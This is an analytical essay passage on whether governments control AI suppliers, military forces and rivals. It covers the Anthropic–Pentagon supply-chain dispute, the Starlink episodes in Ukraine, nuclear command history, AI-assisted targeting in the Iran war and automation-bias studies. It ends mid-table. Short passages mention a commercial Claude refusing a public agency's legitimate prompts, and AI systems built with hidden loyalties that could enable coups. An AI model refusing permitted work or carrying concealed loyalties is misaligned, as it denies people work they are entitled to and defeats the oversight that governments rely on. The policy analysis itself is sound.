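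Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

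Negotiations continued regardless. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, told Amodei in a 4 March email about a new draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could see and block

The two limits existed only in the contract. According to evidence the government did not rebut, after delivering the finished model Anthropic could not view the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring software could not intervene. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company might never have found out.

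Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. In court, the government backed away from the claim that the company had a back door into deployed systems. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It then relied on its distrust of the company.

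Anthropic's real influence came earlier, during training. It cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it trains a replacement, and each time it chooses what the new model will refuse to do. Claude will not help make biological or nuclear weapons, for instance. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave weight to the fact that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

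An example from 2025 came up repeatedly in the California case. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nobody suggested that the company had acted maliciously, but the episode shows that a supplier's training choices can accidentally obstruct a public agency's legitimate work. The Pentagon's main protection is to test each new model before approving it, and Michael's memorandum did not explain why such tests would miss a hidden fault.

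The government had better evidence that Anthropic's staff might interfere. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Michael did not identify any step the company had taken to stop it. Still, a commander could reasonably object to relying on a supplier whose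 permission might be needed during an operation.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which different courts review, so the company sued twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed after Congress raised concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
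| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court | California district court | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |
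| Outcome | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The law also did not let Hegseth make contractors boycott the company in work unrelated to sensitive military systems. It required him to conclude that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the government's record did not show which ones the department had considered.

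Lin separately found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and granted the company high security clearances. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei publicly refused. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties on one that had criticised it.

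In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under § 4713. They held that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes their explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They considered it irrelevant that Anthropic lacked a remote off switch, because the company shapes every new version through training and the military cannot keep using old ones forever. The majority also let Hegseth cut off Claude entirely instead of examining each contractor's use of it.

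The two readings of the statutes are compatible. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The judges' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas noted that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the department had given it a large contract and sought to expand the relationship. Because the department acted only after negotiations failed, he concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to the company's speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this part of the opinion at length.

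Some of the difference comes from what each court had to decide. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motivating factor, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Katsas's account explains well why the department stopped buying Claude, but only Lin's explains why the government also tried to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

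The judges in Washington were also more reluctant to overrule the executive during a war. In April they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In the September ruling, the majority described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

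Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because it lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious tampering. Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions and enforced them honestly. She warned that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat too. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while the law's legislative history points to other kinds of threat.

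The majority's interpretation is very broad. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every large language model, and every developer decides in training what its models will refuse. If no bad motive is necessary, the department could probably exclude almost any AI company it no longer trusted. The argument for the government is that a military should not have to prove malice before it drops a tool that may fail in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

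On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's order still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

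### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes contract language that lets the department use OpenAI's AI "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. But OpenAI also listed three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

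OpenAI relies more on technology than on contractual prohibitions to enforce these limits. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates and can update. It does not install them on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon. It says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses the red lines. It criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

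OpenAI therefore accepted broader wording than Anthropic but kept more practical control. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier could interfere during an operation, the OpenAI arrangement should have worried it more than Claude Gov. The Decoder observed in March that it was unclear why officials accepted restrictions from one company and not the other. They may have cared most about the principle that no supplier can forbid a lawful use. The phrase "all lawful purposes" is also open to interpretation, and the department would be the first to interpret it. Amodei, who had an obvious interest, told his staff that the safety layer OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater". Lin's findings suggest another explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them in public.

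Axios reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI had also accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. This competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier has much more power if the military depends on a service the supplier runs. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukrainian forces used Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, to communicate and to guide drones. SpaceX controls where its terminals can connect.

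In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work there, and the attack failed. Musk has confirmed that he refused an emergency request to activate coverage as far as Sevastopol. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

It is less clear whether Musk ever switched off a service that Ukrainian troops were already using. In the biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during the attack. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and Isaacson corrected the account. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that Ukrainian troops had lost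 communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Even by Musk's account, SpaceX, a private supplier, refused to provide the service Ukraine wanted for a wartime attack, a power Anthropic never had over Claude Gov. But Ukraine had no legal authority over SpaceX, an American company. Musk said in 2023 that he would have turned the service on if the US president had directed him to, which suggests he distinguished between a foreign customer and his own government. The Pentagon later signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine but did not publish the terms.

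### What would change with a single supplier

In the Anthropic dispute, the state chose its supplier, planned its operations and decided whether a new model was fit for use. Once it had Claude Gov, it also controlled what its staff used the model for, subject to its own rules on human judgment in the use of force. Anthropic decided whether to sell, on what terms, and how to train the next version. The two limits gave Anthropic a contractual right but very little effective control. It could complain about a breach if it learned of one, or stop supplying new models.

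The case is therefore weak evidence for premise 2. Even if the contract had survived, the company could not have prevented a use that military leaders had ordered. Starlink is stronger evidence, but mainly about states that depend on a foreign company's service. OpenAI's cloud arrangement falls between the two, because the company can monitor use and change its safeguards but is not publicly known to have blocked a military operation.

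If there had been only one capable supplier, the Pentagon would have had much less bargaining power, because excluding that company would have meant accepting a less capable model or none. The company could have insisted on its two limits with more confidence. Even with rivals available, Trump allowed six months to replace Anthropic. By April, weeks after the ban, news outlets reported that the NSA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model and that White House officials were discussing further collaboration with the company.

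The government would still have had its legal powers, as it showed in June when it forced two Anthropic models off the market. But an order to withdraw a product doesn't help a military that needs it, so the Defense Production Act would have become a more serious option. If a court allowed it, the government could probably have compelled delivery of an existing model, which the supplier could not then switch off. Compelling the company to build a good successor would have been harder, since engineers can resign and officials may not be able to tell when a laboratory is holding back. The government would therefore have depended on the supplier for the next model, and for the existing one too if it ran only on the supplier's servers.

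## How firmly do political leaders control their own weapons?

A government that changes its AI supplier still has to get its own forces to do what it wants. A leader's decision passes through staffs, commanders, crews and, increasingly, software before it reaches a weapon, and premise 2 is that the outcome can differ from the decision. Much of the best evidence is about nuclear weapons. Leaders have tried harder to control these than any others, and governments have declassified many records about them.

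### Orders and the organisations that carry them out

Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a president, wants something done and relies on an agent, such as an army or a laboratory, to do it. The agent knows more about the work and may want something slightly different. The American political scientist Peter Feaver applied the idea to soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003), in which officers weigh what they would gain by departing from their orders against the risk of punishment. In its simplest form, an agent disobeys when

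g > p × c

where g is the gain from disobeying, p the chance that the principal finds out and c the cost of the punishment. If the punishment costs ten times as much as disobedience gains, a one-in-ten chance of detection is just enough to deter it. Leaders can watch more closely or punish more harshly, but watching takes staff and expertise, and it is hard to punish the only people who understand a weapon.

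The formula covers people who choose to disobey. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, explains how an organisation can depart from a leader's wishes without anyone deciding to disobey. In Allison's organisational model, a government is a loose set of organisations that act through established routines, which leaders can start or stop but can't easily redesign in a crisis. For example, the Soviet leadership wanted to put missiles in Cuba secretly, but the construction crews laid out the sites as they did at home, with little camouflage, and American analysts recognised the pattern in aerial photographs.

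Stephen Krasner, who distinguished the four senses of sovereignty described earlier, attacked Allison's approach in a 1972 article. He argued that presidents choose the heads of organisations and can override routines when they care enough. He also warned that blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders escape responsibility. This warning applies whenever a leader's claim to have lost control is also a convenient excuse.

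### Eisenhower's advance permission

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver described the central difficulty of nuclear command as the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and must never work otherwise. Measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. If only the president can release a weapon, an enemy could disable the whole arsenal by killing the president, but letting many officers release it adds the risk that one of them will do so by mistake.

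President Dwight Eisenhower gave priority to ensuring that nuclear weapons could always be used when needed. In late 1959 he approved instructions that gave top commanders advance authority to use them in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The main scenario was a Soviet first strike that cut communications with Washington (Los Angeles Times, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Eisenhower had already approved instructions for air defence in the mid-1950s, according to Burr (2001), who published the main text after an eight-year effort to get it declassified. American war plans then envisaged using thousands of air defence weapons against Soviet bombers, and advance permission made those deployments more dangerous, according to the National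 Security Archive (2010).

Eisenhower knew how much authority he was delegating. A 1956 policy statement, reproduced in President and the Bomb's *Basic National Security Policy*, had reserved any decision on advance authorisation for the president. The instructions also contained limits. The Atlantic commander's copy, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told him to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. According to the National Security Archive, documents released later show that presidents accepted almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

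The president deliberately delegated his control through these instructions, so no officer disobeyed him. Ten days into John F. Kennedy's presidency, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a major Soviet attack could start a nuclear war if he could not reach Kennedy. Kennedy had the authority to cancel the instructions, but they appear to have stayed in force under him and Lyndon Johnson because the fear of losing contact with Washington remained.

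### 27 October 1962

On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to avoid war, but their forces came close to starting one in several places.

The Soviet submarine B-59 was near the American quarantine line around Cuba with one nuclear torpedo. US Navy ships were dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The Americans had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the submarine crews apparently never found out. Temperatures on board were extreme and equipment was breaking down, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with the submarine, helped calm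 him, and B-59 surfaced.

Arkhipov told the story less dramatically at a Moscow conference in 1997. He said that after the submarine surfaced, an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. The danger, he said, was that Savitsky might instinctively order an emergency dive, and then nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane was really attacking. A press report held by the National Security Archive notes that he played down how close Savitsky came to firing. But the Archive points out that his account still implies the captain could have used the torpedo. The submarine captains' recollections of their orders conflict. Most describe a rule requiring Moscow's permission, but no coded lock enforced it.

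US leaders knew even less, and Kennedy's advisers discussed the signalling charges without knowing that the submarines had nuclear weapons. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) records that the Navy still did not know this on 31 October, when it forced another submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo to the surface.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s to protect him. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found that the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because the Air Force had loaded them under its alert procedures.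 In practice, the pilots could decide whether to fire them. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not hear about the lost U-2 until more than an hour after it entered Soviet airspace.

Maultsby's flight fits Allison's model closely. The air-sampling missions were routine, nobody at the top had thought to suspend them, and nobody disobeyed. Soviet generals in Cuba shot down a different U-2 that day without Khrushchev's approval, which is better evidence of agents exceeding their orders. Neither leader retaliated. Both became more anxious to settle, partly because they could see that they were losing control of events, and they reached a deal the next day.

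### The Soviet germ weapons programme

Outsiders can mistake a government's deception for a loss of control over its weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons but had no system of inspection. Over the next two decades it built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

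In the early years, Soviet leaders were plainly in charge of the biological weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces its expansion to decisions by the Communist Party's leaders under Leonid Brezhnev. Those leaders ordered the violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, so this period offers little evidence about weak control.

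Mikhail Gorbachev's position is harder to judge. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1986. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on a Soviet official's private papers, which include a memorandum about the programme that a Politburo member sent to Gorbachev on 15 May 1990. Gorbachev therefore knew about the programme by then at the latest, yet he kept denying it to Western leaders. Some historians think he feared a confrontation with the military, while others think he wanted to preserve the programme or avoid admitting that his country had lied.

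In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Mikhail Gorbachev's successor in the Kremlin, told the British foreign secretary that the biological weapons programme was still going and that the specialists running it were fanatics who would not stop voluntarily. He banned the work that April. But the general he chose to oversee the dismantling was a veteran of the chemical weapons programme, and Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Yeltsin may have meant what he said and lacked the power to enforce the ban, though he also had nothing to lose by blaming the scientists.

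Political leaders seem to have controlled the creation of the programme well but its closure poorly. Scientists and officers had careers and secrets to protect, and leaders in Moscow had few independent experts who could tell whether a laboratory had really stopped. In Feaver's terms, the scientists and officers had much to gain from continuing and little chance of being caught.

### The A.Q. Khan network

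Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, brought home designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from a job in the Netherlands in the 1970s and ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya, which also received a bomb design. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, saying he had acted without government authorisation, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

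Musharraf argued in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that Khan had deceived the state. The claim is plausible because Pakistan's rulers had given Khan money, secrecy and freedom from audit so that he could build a bomb quickly. They could not easily supervise him afterwards, and he had become a national hero. Musharraf wrote that he grew suspicious and removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001, which suggests that Musharraf had some control but used it late.

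Sceptics find it hard to believe that the army missed so much. Khan's laboratory was under military guard, and North Korea was supplying Pakistan with missile technology that the army wanted. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. He had an obvious motive to share the blame, and Musharraf had a motive to confine it to him. Pakistan never let American or international investigators question Khan directly.

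*Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, concluded that official involvement varied from deal to deal. State approval is most plausible for the North Korean deal, in which Pakistan got something in return. Libya paid the network in cash, so private profit better explains that sale. The distinction mattered to foreign governments deciding whether to trust Pakistan's promises, because giving the state a reason to stop cheating would not be enough if it could not supervise its own laboratory. It would then need auditors and guards.

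### Locks, rules and eight decades without unauthorised use

Despite these cases, nobody is known to have fired or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority since the first were built in 1945, although tens of thousands have existed.

Technology and procedures help political leaders control nuclear weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. A crew without the code could not arm the weapon, and later versions of the lock disabled it after a few wrong attempts. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. To launch American land-based missiles, two officers in an underground control centre must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

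The armed forces did not always welcome these restrictions. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that until 1977 Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Britain never put coded locks on its submarine missiles and has relied on training and discipline instead. Neither country has had an unauthorised launch, which suggests that organisational habits do much to prevent one.

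Custody of nuclear weapons has not always been reliable. In August 2007, an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

A clean record is also limited statistical evidence. If the chance of unauthorised use were the same every year, 81 years without any would rule out only an annual risk above about 3.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. An annual risk of 2 per cent would still be alarming, but it would leave about a one in five chance of 81 years without unauthorised use. The number of near misses in 1962 is a reason not to treat the record as proof of safety.

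Even so, the strongest form of premise 2, that leaders cannot direct their forces, does not fit these facts. Leaders had a great deal of control when they decided it mattered, funded it and kept checking it. They had much less when they delegated authority in advance, let routines continue unexamined or left a specialist organisation uninspected. Nuclear weapons were also unusually easy to control, since they were few, expensive and stored in known places, and in peacetime their commanders had hours or days to follow procedure.

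### What AI does to the decision to strike

Military AI offers few of those advantages. The American war on Iran in 2026 gave the clearest evidence so far of how it changes command. The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines radar signals, drone and satellite images, and intercepted communications. Maven can list and rank targets and suggest which unit should attack them and with what weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how an officer can go from finding a target to ordering a strike by clicking on one screen.

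US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the bombing campaign in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026), or about one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the opening days of American and Israeli bombing covered more targets per day than any campaign in recent decades. These rates do not measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers work in parallel and planners prepare some target lists before a war. But careful checking takes people, and the number of targets can now grow much faster than the number of staff available to check them.

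Testimony from Gaza about review time is more direct. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this, describing the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check information.

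On 28 February, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. But by September, Pentagon investigators had found that old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

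The mistake resembled those Allison described. The school occupied a former military site. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, reports that satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

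The two explanations of the strike are compatible, because people made the original error and the software gave others a reason not to look for it. Leaders wanted to hit military targets, but their forces hit a school even though nobody defied an order and they followed the process they were given. Some people in the Pentagon realised within hours that the United States was responsible, but President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the investigation was finished.

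With other weapons, nobody can intervene after launch. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026, AI-guided Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine with no link to their operators. The drones' developers had trained them to recognise fuel canisters. One drone went off course and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Russian commanders chose to send the drones but could not call them back once they were in the air.

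### Experiments on deference to machine advice

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it properly. Witnesses raised a similar concern in Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

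Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how readily people defer to a machine's advice about killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images, identified each as showing enemies or civilians, and then decided whether to fire a missile. After each first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants, who did not know its advice was random, could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

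Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

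The participants in both experiments were mostly civilians, with no training for the task and no lives at stake. A professional officer might be more sceptical, or might be more deferential after seeing the system perform well for weeks. Still, the results suggest that a short introductory course could make matters worse, because it may move people from distrust to unearned confidence. They also matter for the safeguard of final human approval, which catches few errors if the officer usually adopts the machine's view.

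### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive bans no type of weapon. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before forces receive them. Exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

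"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes it to mean that people must be able to understand a system, intervene and override it. American officials have described a looser standard, under which a person decides how, when and where to use a weapon but need not control it manually. Under that standard, a commander could comply with the rule by launching a drone like the ones over Zaporizhzhia, if it had passed its tests and reviews.

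The department last revised the directive in January 2023, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 had apparently dropped the human judgment requirement, but the directive remained in place. On 5 June, Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon had published no new version by early December.

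The same memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. Biden's guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from the decisions and actions involved in using nuclear weapons. A defence law of December 2024 still commits the United States to requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

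The directive also barely covers software such as Maven. Because an officer approves each target, the weapon is not selecting targets itself, and the strictest reviews do not apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the department treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right when it can select and engage targets without an operator. Just Security favors tightening the existing definitions instead. CSIS's proposal would close part of the gap, but it probably still would not cover Minab, where people made the final decision.

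Leaders also need staff to apply their rules. Government auditors found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were still unfinished in April, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. These problems come from the department's own staffing and priorities, which its leaders can change.

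### Could automation tighten central control?

Some writers argue instead that automation can strengthen leaders' control. People can refuse orders, leak them or carry them out slowly, while software that works as intended does none of these. It can also record every action, which raises the chance of detection in Feaver's calculation. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. A system that had compared the target list with the 2019 note about the school might have prevented the strike.

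Soviet leaders used partial automation to make retaliation possible if they could not order it themselves, a problem Eisenhower had solved by delegating authority to commanders. Their Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, allowed a small team in a deep bunker to order retaliation if leaders had activated the system, communications had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Designers had considered a fully automatic version, but they built one that left the order to the team. With Perimeter, Moscow did not have to give many commanders advance authority to launch, and it had less need to launch at the first warning of an attack.

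Automating weapons also removes human judgment, which can protect or thwart leaders. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saved his leaders from a mistake when he decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. In August 1991, members of the Soviet special forces unit Alpha helped defeat a coup by refusing its leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with automated forces would no longer need soldiers to agree. They add that whoever builds the systems could give them hidden loyalties, so the leader would still have to trust the programmers.

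Central control over automated weapons depends on who can inspect and change the software. Trump's June memorandum forbids any arrangement that lets a company disable or alter a military system without government approval, which addresses the concern behind the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum does not give officials the skill to find a fault or a hidden instruction in a model they did not build.

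*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is consolidating its drone programmes in a single Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by October 2027. A defence secretary should find one headquarters easier to supervise than several competing services, but an error in shared software could spread to more weapons. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to put human judgment requirements into law. A Senate panel approved its own rules in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The command's planners have noted that the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

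## Can a nation control what its rivals build, or even its own response?

Even a government with full control over its own companies and armed forces would have no authority over a rival country's laboratories. Premise 3 is that a state cannot decide what its rivals build, and premise 4 is that those rivals largely force its choices. The evidence supports premise 3 better. Governments have delayed rivals' programmes but have seldom decided their outcome. They have also had more freedom in their own response than they usually admit, and several have raced when their rivals were not competing.

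### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and all of them may spend more without becoming safer. This can happen even if no government wants a war, because each is unsure what the others intend.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. A state can protect itself with fortresses without alarming its rivals, because fortresses can't be used to invade. Advanced AI has no obvious equivalent. An AI model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can fix them can also find the same flaws in a rival's software. Nobody yet knows whether such models will help attackers or defenders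 more.

### A game of restraint and racing

In a simple game that models the dilemma, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 1 |

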